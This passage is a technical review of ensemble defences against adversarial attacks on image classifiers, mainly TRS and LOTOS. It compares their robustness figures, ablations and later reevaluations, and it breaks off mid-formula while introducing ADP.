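A function with small gradients can still have high curvature, as a sine wave with low amplitude and high frequency does. But limiting the gradient norm over a whole neighbourhood also limits the error of a linear approximation to the loss. If no gradient in the neighbourhood has norm above B, any two gradients there differ by at most 2B, so the approximation at a distance ε is off by at most 2Bε. A β-smooth loss allows an error of up to βε²/2, so the norm limit gives the same error bound at that distance as smoothness with β = 4B/ε. With B = 1 and ε =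 0.5, this gives β = 8, which is a loose limit.

### One epoch of training

At the start of epoch m out of M, the program sets the radius of the ball to

rₘ = r₀ + (r_M − r₀) · m/M

so the radius grows in a straight line from a small value to its final one. With r₀ = 0.1 and r_M = 0.3, for example, it reaches 0.2 halfway through training. A small ball at the start presumably lets the members learn to classify before they have to be flat over a wide area.

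For each batch, the program takes one pair of members at a time. It computes both members' input gradients at the training images and the absolute value of the cosine between them. It then searches for x̂ with projected gradient descent, taking six steps of size r/3 in directions that increase the summed gradient length. Together, these steps can move a pixel by up to 2r, the full width of the ball. After processing every pair, the program averages the penalties, adds the average cross-entropy loss and updates each member's weights.

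The search takes a lot of compute because every step needs a second backward pass. With three pairs, six steps and two members per pair, the loss as written needs 36 of these double passes for every batch, before the passes that update the weights. The number grows with N(N − 1), so eight members would need 336.

On one RTX 2080 graphics card, TRS took 1,292 seconds per CIFAR-10 epoch, compared with 139 for GAL and 350 for DVERGE, an earlier method that trains each member to resist perturbations made against the others. At that rate, 200 epochs take about three days with TRS and about 19 hours with DVERGE. The gap was smaller on MNIST, where an epoch took 302 seconds with TRS, 184 with DVERGE and 107 with GAL.

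Using fewer search steps can reduce the computation. On MNIST, *TRS* reports accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.15 of 70.1% with 1 search step, 85.1% with 6 and 85.5% with 20. A single step was enough to beat DVERGE, which scored 28.8%.

### Accuracy under attack

The main experiments used three ResNet-20 members on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training ran for 120 epochs on MNIST and 200 on the other two. The PGD attack took 50 steps of size ε/5 from five random starts. The comparison included GAL, DVERGE and adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which encourages the members to differ in the probabilities they give to wrong labels. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

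| Method | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 91.6% | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS | 86.7% | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

TRS was the most robust under PGD, but its clean accuracy was about five points lower than DVERGE's and more than seven points lower than that of a standard ensemble, which reached 94.1%. The attack budgets were also small, and at ε = 0.02 the attack already fooled TRS on most images.

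On CIFAR-100, TRS was 23.0% accurate under PGD at ε = 0.01, compared with 11.3% for DVERGE and 5.4% for GAL. At ε = 0.02, all three were below 6%. TRS's lead was much larger on MNIST, where it kept 85.1% accuracy at ε = 0.15, compared with 28.8% for DVERGE.

Longer attacks barely lowered TRS's accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, raising the number of PGD steps from 50 to 1,000 lowered it from 50.5% to 50.2%, while ADP's fell from 9.0% to 2.9%. Under APGD, TRS's accuracy was 48.6%. These results make it less likely that TRS looked robust only because the attack stopped too early. But attacks designed for ensembles have since done more damage to TRS than to DVERGE.

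TRS did worse than DVERGE under FGSM, the weaker single-step attack. *TRS* explains this with plots of the decision boundaries around test images. DVERGE's boundary was far from the images along the gradient, the only direction FGSM uses, while TRS kept its predictions more consistent across several directions. This explanation is plausible, though the plots show only two-dimensional slices around a few images.

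The gap between FGSM and PGD also shows how well the penalty controls curvature, since PGD's extra steps strengthen the attack little when the loss is almost linear. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, TRS scored 95.6% under FGSM and 93.0% under PGD, so its members behaved almost linearly. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02, it scored 44.2% and 15.1%, which suggests that much curvature remained. An adversarially trained ensemble in the same study had a gap of only about three points at the same ε.

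Transfer attacks from standard ensembles had much less effect on TRS. The attacker made 18 attempts per image, and the results on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| ℓ∞ budget ε | GAL | DVERGE | TRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.6% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| 0.02 | 58.9% | 69.0% | 76.1% |
| 0.04 | 22.0% | 28.2% | 55.0% |
| 0.07 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 26.7% |

DVERGE is slightly ahead at the smallest budget, but only because it classifies more clean images correctly. The attack lowered DVERGE's accuracy by 8.6 points at that budget and TRS's by 4.4. These figures are weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows the defence, since all the substitutes were standard ensembles. At ε = 0.02, a white-box attacker reduced TRS's accuracy to 15.1%, compared with 76.1% under the transfer attack.

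*TRS* also tested three attacks that other researchers had designed to transfer well, all at ε = 0.05. These attacks left TRS with 45.1–50.0% accuracy and DVERGE with 32.4–38.3%. The ordinary attack with 18 attempts had reduced DVERGE to 14.4% at the same ε, so the specialised attacks, each run from a single substitute ensemble, were the easier test.

### The contribution of each penalty

*TRS* retrained the ensemble with each penalty alone. This ablation is the most direct evidence of whether the gains came from orthogonality or smoothness. The first two columns of results are for MNIST and the last three are for CIFAR-10. CW is Carlini and Wagner's attack.

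| Training | PGD, ε = 0.15 | CW | PGD, ε = 0.02 | CW | FGSM, ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 0.0% | 58.6% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 35.0% |
| Smoothness only | 80.7% | 86.2% | 13.8% | 43.0% | 9.3% |
| Both | 85.1% | 92.6% | 15.1% | 58.1% | 24.9% |

Under PGD, nearly all of the robustness came from smoothness. The cosine penalty alone left accuracy at 0.0%, even at ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10. When the members were also smooth, it added 4.4 points on MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues' dispersion term and the one in EDLCM likewise had little effect alone and gave a modest gain when combined with another method.

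The cosine penalty looks much better under FGSM than under PGD. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble trained with this penalty alone was 56.1% accurate under FGSM at ε = 0.02, compared with 44.2% for full TRS, but it misclassified every image under PGD at ε = 0.01. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, which is where the penalty acts. Such a large difference between the two attacks is a typical sign of gradient masking and shows why a single-step attack is a poor test of this kind of training.

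Even the small PGD gains are uncertain. *TRS* reports a standard deviation below 0.3 points across ten repeats of the attacks with different random seeds. That measures the randomness of the attack on one trained ensemble, not how much the results would differ if the ensemble were trained again.

Results on MNIST also varied widely with the settings. *TRS* tried eight combinations of two cosine weights (one five times the other), two smoothness weights and two final radii, and accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.15 ranged from 57.4% to 85.1%. With the lower cosine weight and a radius of 0.3, raising the smoothness weight λb from 2.5 to 10 reduced accuracy from 85.1% to 57.4%. With a radius of 0.4, the same change increased it from 62.6% to 82.6%. The headline results used the best of the eight combinations. Since changing one weight can shift accuracy by at least 20 points, the 4.4-point advantage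 reported for adding the cosine term could come from the choice of settings.

Orthogonality contributed more under the CW attack, where it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.0% to 58.1%. This may be because CW penalises the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, and orthogonal gradients always help linear members in that norm. They may give no protection against PGD, which limits the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm.

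Another reason lies in how *TRS* ran the attack. CW has no fixed perturbation budget. It minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is the right label's margin over its nearest rival and c sets how much the attack values a wrong answer over a small perturbation. *TRS* held c constant instead of searching for the best value for each image. If f is linear with gradient h, the best δ has length c‖h‖/2 and lowers the margin by c‖h‖²/2. Three orthogonal gradients of equal length average to a gradient 1/√3 as long, so the margin falls by only a third as much as with parallel ones. An attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget would still achieve 1/√3, or 58%, of the parallel drop. Holding c constant therefore exaggerates the benefit of orthogonality, because the attack also chooses a shorter perturbation.

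The paper's main results table gives the constant as c = 0.1 for the 58.1% on CIFAR-10, but its ablation table gives c = 1.0 for the same figure. The comparison between the three ensembles still holds if all of them were tested against the same attack, but the strength of that attack is uncertain.

### Smoothness at the image or around it

A simpler version of TRS penalises gradient length at the training image, without searching for x̂. Both versions include the cosine penalty, and their accuracy under PGD was as follows.

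| Where the gradient is short | MNIST, ε = 0.15 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the image only | 30.2% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| In the surrounding ball | 85.1% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The difference is far larger than any gain from the cosine penalty under PGD. Together with the 70.1% that a single search step achieved on MNIST, it suggests that moving the penalty away from the training image matters more than finding the exact worst point.

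A one-dimensional classifier shows why. Let z be the distance from an image to the decision boundary, and let the loss be log(1 + e^(−kz)), whose slope has magnitude k/(1 + e^(kz)). At z = 0.1, a confident classifier with k = 100 has a slope of magnitude 0.0045, while a less confident one with k = 10 has a slope of magnitude 2.7. A penalty on the slope at the image therefore strongly favours the confident classifier, even though the same perturbation fools both.

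The neighbourhood penalty uses the largest slope within 0.1 of the image. This ball reaches the decision boundary, where the slope is 50 for the confident classifier and 5 for the other, so high confidence at the image no longer hides the steep slope nearby. If training moves the confident classifier's boundary out to 0.2, the largest slope in the ball drops from 50 to 0.0045. The penalty therefore encourages a larger margin.

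The maximum curvature within the ball also falls in this example, from 2,500 when the boundary is at 0.1 to about 0.45 when it is at 0.2. A cross-entropy loss near a decision boundary can therefore have both small gradients and low curvature, although neither guarantees the other.

### Transfer between the trained members

*TRS* measured transfer by attacking each member with 50-step PGD and testing the perturbed images on the other two. The budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 0.04 on CIFAR-10, large enough to fool the attacked member almost every time. Averaging the six ordered pairs in each ensemble gives these success rates.

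| Ensemble | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92% | 98% |
| GAL | 84% | 78% |
| DVERGE | 17% | 14% |
| TRS | 30% | 23% |

TRS reduced transfer considerably, and DVERGE reduced it further, but DVERGE was less robust than TRS to white-box PGD on all three datasets. This suggests that low transfer is not the main source of robustness. The comparison is imperfect because the transfer tests used larger budgets than the white-box tests, but it agrees with the ablation, in which making the members smooth mattered more than making their gradients differ.

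The averages also don't show how much the rates varied between pairs of TRS members, which on MNIST was from 14.5% to 45.8%. An attacker who needs two wrong votes out of three can choose the pair that is easiest to fool together.

GAL has a cosine penalty but no smoothness term, and its members still shared most perturbations. *TRS* attributes this to the lack of smoothness. The two methods also differ in other ways, including the form of the cosine penalty, so the ablation with one penalty removed is stronger evidence for that explanation than the comparison with GAL.

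### Adding adversarial training

TRS makes perturbations harder to find, but unlike adversarial training, it does not train on images perturbed to raise the loss. *TRS* tested whether the two methods work together, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on MNIST for the adversarial training. The accuracy figures here count only images that the ensemble classified correctly before the attack.

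| CIFAR-10 attack | Adversarial training | With TRS added |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 88.4% | 90.7% |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 76.1% | 76.6% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.04 | 60.0% | 58.0% |

The gain from adding TRS to adversarial training had almost disappeared at ε = 0.02, and TRS made the result slightly worse under FGSM at that budget. On MNIST, the gains against white-box PGD were below one percentage point. TRS helped much more against a transfer attack on MNIST at ε = 0.4, twice the budget used in training. Adversarial training alone still classified 8.1% of the originally correct images correctly under this attack, compared with 98.5% for the combination.

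The comparison counts only correctly classified images, so it doesn't reflect any loss of clean accuracy. TRS lowers clean accuracy on its own. If it also does so when combined with adversarial training, a gain of half a point on the correctly classified images could be a loss over the whole test set.

TRS without adversarial training classified 86.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 50.5% under PGD at ε = 0.01, so it kept about 58% of its correct answers. At ε = 0.02 it kept about 17%. Adversarial training alone kept 88.4% at ε = 0.01 and 76.1% at ε = 0.02. TRS would have the higher overall accuracy at ε = 0.01 only if the adversarially trained ensemble's clean accuracy were below about 57%.

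### Later uses of TRS

Other researchers have since retrained TRS as a baseline, with weaker results. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) trained ensembles of three ResNet-18s with TRS's default settings. They also tested DLA, another type of image classifier. They attacked each ensemble with images made by running 50-step PGD on separately trained substitutes, and counted only images that the target had classified correctly before the attack. The table compares TRS with an unprotected ensemble.

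| Networks and data | Unprotected | TRS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 30.3% | 30.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 15.2% | 12.3% |
| DLA, CIFAR-10 | 26.7% | 31.2% |
| DLA, CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 23.2% |

With ResNet-18, TRS had no clear effect on robustness on CIFAR-10 and lowered it on CIFAR-100, probably because the default penalty weights were too weak for the larger network. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.4%, less than one percentage point below the unprotected ensemble, whereas the original ResNet-20 ensemble lost more than seven points. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues did not tune the settings, so their results show only that TRS does not carry over automatically to a new network.

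They then combined TRS with their own method, LOTOS, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input and pushes corresponding layers of different members to respond to different inputs. With the ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, the combination reached 41.5%, compared with 36.3% for LOTOS alone, but clean accuracy fell by about two points. On CIFAR-100 it reached 20.7%, only half a point more than LOTOS alone, while clean accuracy fell from 76.6% to 67.2%.

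In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training for every ensemble they compared. Each ensemble had three ResNet-20s and was tested at ε = 0.031, close to the common limit of 8/255. They trained TRS and GAL on images perturbed against the whole ensemble, but DVERGE on images perturbed against single members. On CIFAR-10, TRS was 80.4% accurate on clean images, 45.7% under 20-step PGD and 39.1% under AutoAttack. DVERGE did better on all three, with 85.4%, 48.7% and 44.3%. On CIFAR-100, TRS was slightly more accurate than DVERGE under PGD, at 23.7% against 22.8%, but slightly less accurate under AutoAttack.

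In this comparison, TRS's AutoAttack accuracy was only about four points higher than GAL's on CIFAR-10 and two points higher on CIFAR-100. In the original experiments without adversarial training, the difference under PGD at ε = 0.01 was 42 points on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training also flattens the loss, so an explicit smoothness penalty probably adds less.

In Li and colleagues' ablation, plain adversarial training of the same kind of ensemble, without any diversity penalty, reached 56.4% under PGD, more than ten points above TRS. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because each member of the plain ensemble had its own optimiser, while the TRS members shared one of a different type. Li and colleagues argue that sharing an optimiser makes the members' updates conflict.

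Li and colleagues proposed a loss term that gives extra weight to images on which the other members disagree. Adding it to TRS raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 39.1% to 45.7% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Adding it to GAL raised AutoAttack accuracy from 34.7% to 44.2%, which narrowed the gap between the two methods to less than two points. Li and colleagues also tested ensembles of three different ResNets and of four identical ones, but they list the same TRS figures for both, to two decimal places. The GAL figures are also the same for both. This is probably a copying error, so the results are weak evidence about how TRS behaves with mixed or larger ensembles.

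## Why smoother members can share more weaknesses

TRS treats smoothness as an aid to diversity, because smooth members keep their gradients orthogonal over a longer distance. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that making the members of an ensemble smoother, with no other change, made each member harder to fool but also made a perturbation that did fool one member more likely to fool the others. They designed LOTOS to counter this. *Training Robust Ensembles Requires Rethinking Lipschitz Continuity* (Ebrahimpour Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny restated the finding in a December 2025 thesis. In the thesis, the extra transfer is useful for removing training data from a model, because the removal method works better when adversarial examples for the old model also fool the retrained one.

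### Clipping the layers of three networks

A smooth member has a low Lipschitz constant, which the researchers control through each layer's spectral norm, its largest singular value. Their algorithm, FastClip, lowers only this value, whereas dividing the layer's weights by the norm would shrink every direction by the same factor. FastClip updates its estimate of the value at every training step and cuts the value to a limit C every hundred steps. With C = 1, no dense or convolutional layer can increase the distance between two inputs.

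Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs during training, interferes with this smoothing. In a small test network, as the limit on the convolution's spectral norm decreased, the spectral norm of the batch normalisation layer after it rose, so the two layers together became only slightly smoother. The main experiment therefore used ResNet-18s without batch normalisation.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained ensembles of three such networks at several values of C. They attacked each member with 50-step PGD and tested the successful perturbations on the other two. They then averaged the conditional transfer rate over the six ordered pairs and over three ensembles trained from different random seeds. As C fell, both the members' robust accuracy and the transfer rate between them rose. Networks with batch normalisation showed the same pattern.

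In the thesis's experiments with single ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network was 94.8% accurate on clean images and 22.2% accurate under 50-step PGD. A network clipped with C = 1 and without batch normalisation scored 92.1% and 41.4%. Clipping barely helped against the attack when batch normalisation was left in, with scores of 95.3% and 24.5%.

### A bound on the gap between two losses

The researchers motivate the experiment with a proposition. Suppose the losses of F and G both have Lipschitz constant L, and an attack on F moves each input by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε. If R is a model's average loss over the data, then

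|R_F(x + δ) − R_G(x + δ)| ≤ 2Lε + |R_F(x) − R_G(x)|

An attack can change each model's loss by at most Lε, so it can change the difference between the two losses by at most 2Lε. Lowering L therefore lowers the limit on how far apart the losses can be on attacked inputs. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues take a small gap as a sign that the models behave alike, and hence that attacks transfer between them.

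A small gap can also occur when both models are safe. Suppose both have a clean loss of 0.05, with L = 0.2 and ε = 1. No attack can raise either loss above 0.25. A model that answers wrongly gives the right label a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. No attack can therefore make either model answer wrongly, so none can transfer between them.

A larger L doesn't guarantee transfer either. With these clean losses, an attack can fool F only if Lε is at least 0.64. The proposition then allows a gap of at least 1.28, so F's loss could rise to 0.69 while G's stayed at 0.05. The proposition also compares average losses, whereas transfer depends on individual images. If F fails on one half of the images and G on the other half, their average losses can be equal even though no perturbation fools both.

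So the evidence for the effect comes from the experiment. The researchers explain the effect by saying that clipping restricts the weights available in training, so separately trained members end up more alike. This is plausible, but the conditional rate can also rise for another reason.

### What conditional and joint rates count

The bounds in *TRS* assume a small β and limit joint transferability, while the LOTOS experiment limits the Lipschitz constant and measures conditional transferability. Smoothing can raise the conditional rate while lowering the joint rate. Suppose an attack fools one ordinary member on 80% of the images that both members classify correctly, and 60% of the successful perturbations also fool the other member. Both then fail on 48% of the images. After smoothing, the attack fools the first member on only 30% of the images, but 80% of the successful perturbations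 transfer. Both members then fail on 24% of the images.

The transfer rate can rise after smoothing even if the members become no more alike on any image. Suppose that, of 100 images, 30 lie so close to the decision boundaries that the attack fools the first member both before and after smoothing, and 24 of these perturbations transfer. Before smoothing, the attack also fools the first member on 50 images that lie farther away, and 24 of those perturbations transfer too. The transfer rate is then 48 out of 80, or 60%. Smoothing protects the first member on the 50 distant images, so the rate becomes 24 out of 30, or 80%. The published rates average over all the images that fooled the first member, so they don't separate this selection effect from a real increase in similarity.

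Smoothing raises the joint rate only if the conditional rate grows by a larger factor than the attack's success rate shrinks. In the thesis, clipping without batch normalisation cut the share of attacked images that a network got wrong from about 78% to 59%. If the conditional rate started at 60%, it would have to rise above about 79% before the joint rate increased. With batch normalisation, clipping cut the share only to 75.5%, so a rise in the conditional rate from 60% to 62% would cancel the benefit.

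Neither rate measures how often an attacker succeeds by targeting both members at once. A perturbation that fools both must fool the first, so this joint attack cannot succeed more often than the best attack on the first member alone. If the attacks in the example are the best available, smoothing lowers this upper limit from 80% to 30%.

In networks with smooth activations, limiting the layers' spectral norms restricts both the Lipschitz constant and β, and TRS penalises gradient length as a stand-in for curvature. The distinction between the two quantities therefore explains less of the conflict than it might seem to. A more important difference is that TRS adds a cosine penalty. Its members shared far fewer perturbations than ordinary members did, even at budgets where the attack nearly always fooled its first target. LOTOS also combines smoothness with a diversity penalty, but applies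 the penalty to the layers' weights instead of the input gradients.

### How LOTOS separates the members

The leading right singular vector of a layer is the input direction, of length 1, that the layer stretches most. FastClip already computes it. Let A and B be matching layers of two members, with leading vectors v and v′. LOTOS feeds each vector to the other member's layer and measures the length of the output. If both layers stretch the same direction, both outputs are long. The penalty is

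max(0, ‖Av′‖₂ − m) + max(0, ‖Bv‖₂ − m)

where m is the greatest length allowed without a penalty. With C = 1 and m = 0.8, for example, outputs of length 0.9 and 0.7 give a penalty of 0.1. The program adds up these penalties over all layers and pairs of members, scales the sum for the number of layers and members, and adds it, with a weight λ, to the members' average cross-entropy loss.

At m = 0, the penalty would be zero only if each layer gave no output for the other's leading direction. Lower values of m reduced transfer further but made the individual members less accurate and less robust, so the researchers chose 0.8. LOTOS reduced transfer between ResNet-18s by about 20%. When they replaced the singular vectors with random ones, transfer stayed close to that of the ensemble trained with clipping alone, which supports the idea that the reduction depends on the leading directions.

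Penalizing one singular vector per layer would normally not be enough, because a dense layer may stretch its second direction almost as much as its first, and a penalty on the first doesn't affect the second. Convolutions are more constrained. If a layer has one input channel and one output channel, and its padding wraps around the edges of the image, its singular vectors are always waves of different frequencies. Two such layers differ only in how strongly they pass each wave. With a small filter, this strength changes gradually with frequency, so a layer that blocks one wave must also weaken waves of nearby frequencies.

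The researchers turn this into a theorem. If ‖Av′₁‖ is at most e for B's leading vector v′₁, then for B's p-th strongest vector

‖Av′ₚ‖₂ ≤ √( e² + π‖f‖₂²T²p/n )

where f is the filter, T is its number of weights and n is the number of pixels. Take a 3 × 3 filter with nine equal weights that sum to 1, a 32 × 32 image and e = 0. The limit is 0.53 for the tenth vector. By the 37th of the 1,024 vectors it exceeds 1, which is no restriction on a layer already clipped to 1.

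The proof also assumes that B's strongest waves are neighbours in frequency, which isn't always true. For example, a one-dimensional filter that averages each value with the value two places away passes both a constant signal and one that flips sign at every step at full strength. A filter that takes half the difference between adjacent values blocks the constant signal but passes the alternating one at full strength. Making the two filters orthogonal on the constant signal still leaves them sharing the alternating one.

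In the experiments, however, penalising one vector per layer was enough. Penalising 15 lowered transfer by less than one further percentage point, and using 20 or more made training worse. Applying the penalty to the first layer alone worked about as well as applying it to every convolution. This lets LOTOS combine networks of different designs, since their first layers all receive the same image. It lowered transfer in an ensemble of a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a DLA network, though by less than in ensembles with a single design.

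The LOTOS penalty adds little training time beyond clipping. On one A40 graphics card, an epoch for three ResNet-18s took 33 seconds with standard training, 75 with clipping, 79 with LOTOS and 158 with TRS.

### Gains against transfer attacks

The main results come from the same transfer attack that the researchers ran on TRS. Half of the substitutes were clipped.

| Networks and data | Unprotected | Clipped to C = 1 | LOTOS |
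|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 30.3% | 35.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 15.2% | 18.9% | 20.2% |
| DLA, CIFAR-10 | 26.7% | 32.8% | 34.5% |
| DLA, CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.0% |

On CIFAR-10, LOTOS raised the ResNet-18 ensemble's accuracy by 6 points, of which clipping alone accounts for 4.9. Adding LOTOS to TRS with the same networks gave the largest gain, 10.7 points, about half of it from clipping. Clipping made all of these ensembles more robust, even though it increased transfer between the members.

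A further test shows how much the benefit of clipping depends on the attacker. Using ResNet-18s without batch normalisation, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues varied the smoothness of the substitute and measured the accuracy of three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10.

| Attacker's substitute | Unprotected | Clipped to C = 1 | LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not clipped | 19.3% | 39.0% | 43.8% |
| Clipped to 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 27.1% |
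| Clipped to 1.2 | 13.2% | 15.9% | 22.9% |
| Clipped to 1.0 | 13.6% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| Clipped to 0.8 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 18.5% |

Clipping doubled the ensemble's accuracy against attacks built on an ordinary substitute. It made almost no difference when the substitute was clipped to the same limit as the ensemble, and it lowered accuracy when the substitute was smoother. An attacker who knows that the defender clips the layers can clip the substitute too, so the averages in the main results overstate the benefit of clipping. LOTOS kept an advantage in every row. At a limit of 1.0, nearly all of its seven-point lead over the unprotected ensemble came from the orthogonality penalty.

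Adding members also helped much only when LOTOS made them different. When the substitutes included both clipped and unclipped networks, a single clipped network was 26.2% accurate and an ensemble of nine was 27.5% accurate. LOTOS ensembles rose from 32.2% with three members to 45.1% with nine. Ordinary networks also gained little, rising from 16.1% for one to 17.0% for nine. So the members of an ordinary ensemble already shared most of their weaknesses in this test, and clipping did not reduce the benefit of combining members.

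LOTOS added much less to adversarial training. For ResNet-18s under transfer attack, accuracy was 60.1% with adversarial training alone, 60.9% with clipping added and 61.7% with LOTOS. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

The evidence for robustness to white-box attacks is weaker. LOTOS members were individually less robust than members that were only clipped, so lower transfer has to make up for weaker members. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also combined LOTOS with earlier defences and tested the combinations against white-box attacks designed for ensembles. Their conference slides include a table of results that appear to come from this test, although its heading names another experiment. In this table, adding LOTOS raised TRS from 10.3% to 14.5%, a much smaller gain than the 10.7 points under transfer attack, and raised DVERGE from 19.7% to 29.2%.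 Clipping alone accounted for about 70% of the improvement in each case.

### Smooth models as substitutes

Smoothing the substitute made the attack stronger even against ordinary ensembles, whose accuracy fell from 19.3% to between 13% and 16%. The perturbations must have transferred better, because the targets, and therefore their diversity, had not changed. Any member of an ensemble can act as a substitute for the others, so this effect may explain part of the rise in conditional transfer that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured.

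In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training also made substitutes smoother, but it made their gradients less similar to the targets'. They suggest that this happens because perturbed images lie outside the distribution of natural images on which the standard targets are trained. Four kinds of data augmentation, which also shift the training distribution, reduced gradient similarity too, generally by more when the augmentation was stronger. Every member of an adversarially trained ensemble trains on perturbed images, so this explanation gives less reason to expect dissimilar gradients among them.

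Smoothness did not always improve transfer. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, Zhang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 using several substitute models. One was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where nearby weights also give a low training loss. Another combined SAM with a penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its input. The attacks succeeded at these rates.

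| Substitute's training | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.3% | 70.7% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 62.3% | 63.7% |
| SAM | 76.1% | 88.5% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 83.1% | 91.5% |

The input-gradient penalty produced smoother models than SAM, but attacks crafted on those models transferred less well. Against the DenseNet, they did worse than attacks from the standard substitute. SAM's attacks transferred better because its models' input gradients aligned well with those of models trained in many other ways. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the input-gradient penalty did better than SAM. Against a MobileNetV2 at ε = 8/255, attacks succeeded 65.2% of the time with the penalty, 42.3% with SAM and 78.5% with both.

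Given these results, a defender should check the gradients of smooth members before choosing them. SAM might even be a poor way to train ensemble members, because it aligns their gradients. However, Zhang and colleagues were looking for strong substitutes and mostly attacked standard networks. The target in a smooth ensemble is also smooth, which makes it harder to fool.

### Diversity in theories of ensemble attacks

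Attackers often compute one perturbation against several substitutes, and the theory of these attacks also involves both smoothness and diversity. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, define a perturbation's transferability error. They take its average loss over all the models it might meet and subtract this from the highest average loss that any perturbation within the budget could reach. With labels of −1 and 1 and a squared loss, the average loss splits into two parts:

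average of (f − y)² = (average of f − y)² + variance of f

Here, vulnerability means the squared error of the models' average output, and diversity means the variance of their outputs. Suppose the right label is 1 and three models output −1, −1 and 1 on a perturbed image. Their squared-error losses are 4, 4 and 0, with an average of 2.67. The average output is −0.33, which gives a vulnerability of 1.78 and a diversity of 0.89.

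An attacker who faces one unknown model benefits from both terms, and Yao and colleagues advise using strong and varied substitutes. For a defender who averages the members' outputs, the vulnerability term is the ensemble's own loss. By the same identity, if the members' average loss is fixed, more disagreement between them lowers the ensemble's loss, so the defender also benefits from diversity.

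Yao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on transferability error. The bound falls as the attacker adds substitutes, makes them less dependent on one another or reduces their complexity. For simple feedforward networks, the complexity term is proportional to the product of the layers' weight norms divided by the square root of the number of substitutes. The product of weight norms also limits the Lipschitz constant, which links this result to smoothness. But a small transferability error means only that the attack is close to the best one possible. If all the possible targets are very smooth, even the best attack may do little, so this bound has the same limitation as the LOTOS proposition.

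To test the theory, the researchers trained 54 small networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using six designs, three kinds of training-data transformation and three strengths of weight decay, which keeps weights small. They attacked groups of up to 18 of these substitutes and tried the perturbations on a ResNet-18. The perturbations fooled it more often when the group was larger. During the attack, the variance was about a tenth of the loss. In the CIFAR-10 tests with groups of increasing size, it was about a hundredth of the vulnerability term.

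Most of the attack's success came from perturbations that fooled the models on average, much as smoothness provided most of the PGD robustness in the TRS ablation. Diversity may still matter despite the small variance, because models' outputs agree once an attack fools nearly all of them, and none of these networks had a penalty to make it differ from the others. Stronger weight decay sometimes increased the variance late in the attack, so simpler models were not always more alike.

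*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that substitutes and targets come from the same distribution. Its bound on the attacker's expected loss against unknown targets adds the loss on the substitutes, the sharpness of that loss around the adversarial example, and the difference between the substitute and target distributions. The attacker wants all three to be small. Low sharpness helps because a slightly different model is like a slight shift of the loss surface, and an example in a flat region still works after the shift.

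Their attack therefore looks for adversarial examples that still work after a further change designed to undo them, and computes this change separately for each substitute. It also selects substitutes with different weaknesses to cover more of the possible targets. It outperformed 23 earlier attacks on both standard and adversarially trained targets. This theory concerns flatness around the adversarial example, whereas defences such as TRS flatten the loss around the clean image. If that flattening extends to regions where inputs still fool a member, perturbations found there may transfer more easily to the other members.

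## Diversity in outputs and features, and the role of adversarial training

TRS and LOTOS make ensemble members differ in their gradients or layers, while ADP and DVERGE target what the members compute from an image. ADP makes members' scores for the wrong classes differ, and DVERGE finds patterns that mislead one member and trains the others to resist them. Most later methods start from adversarial training, which leaves less room for diversity to improve robustness.

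### Spreading the scores on the wrong classes

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted members that agree on the right label but disagree about the alternatives. For each member, ADP takes the list of probabilities for the wrong classes and scales it to length 1. It then computes all the dot products between the members' lists and takes the determinant D of the resulting matrix. D is 1 when the lists are orthogonal and 0 when two of them are identical. The loss is

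Σₖ Jₖ − α H(F) − β log D

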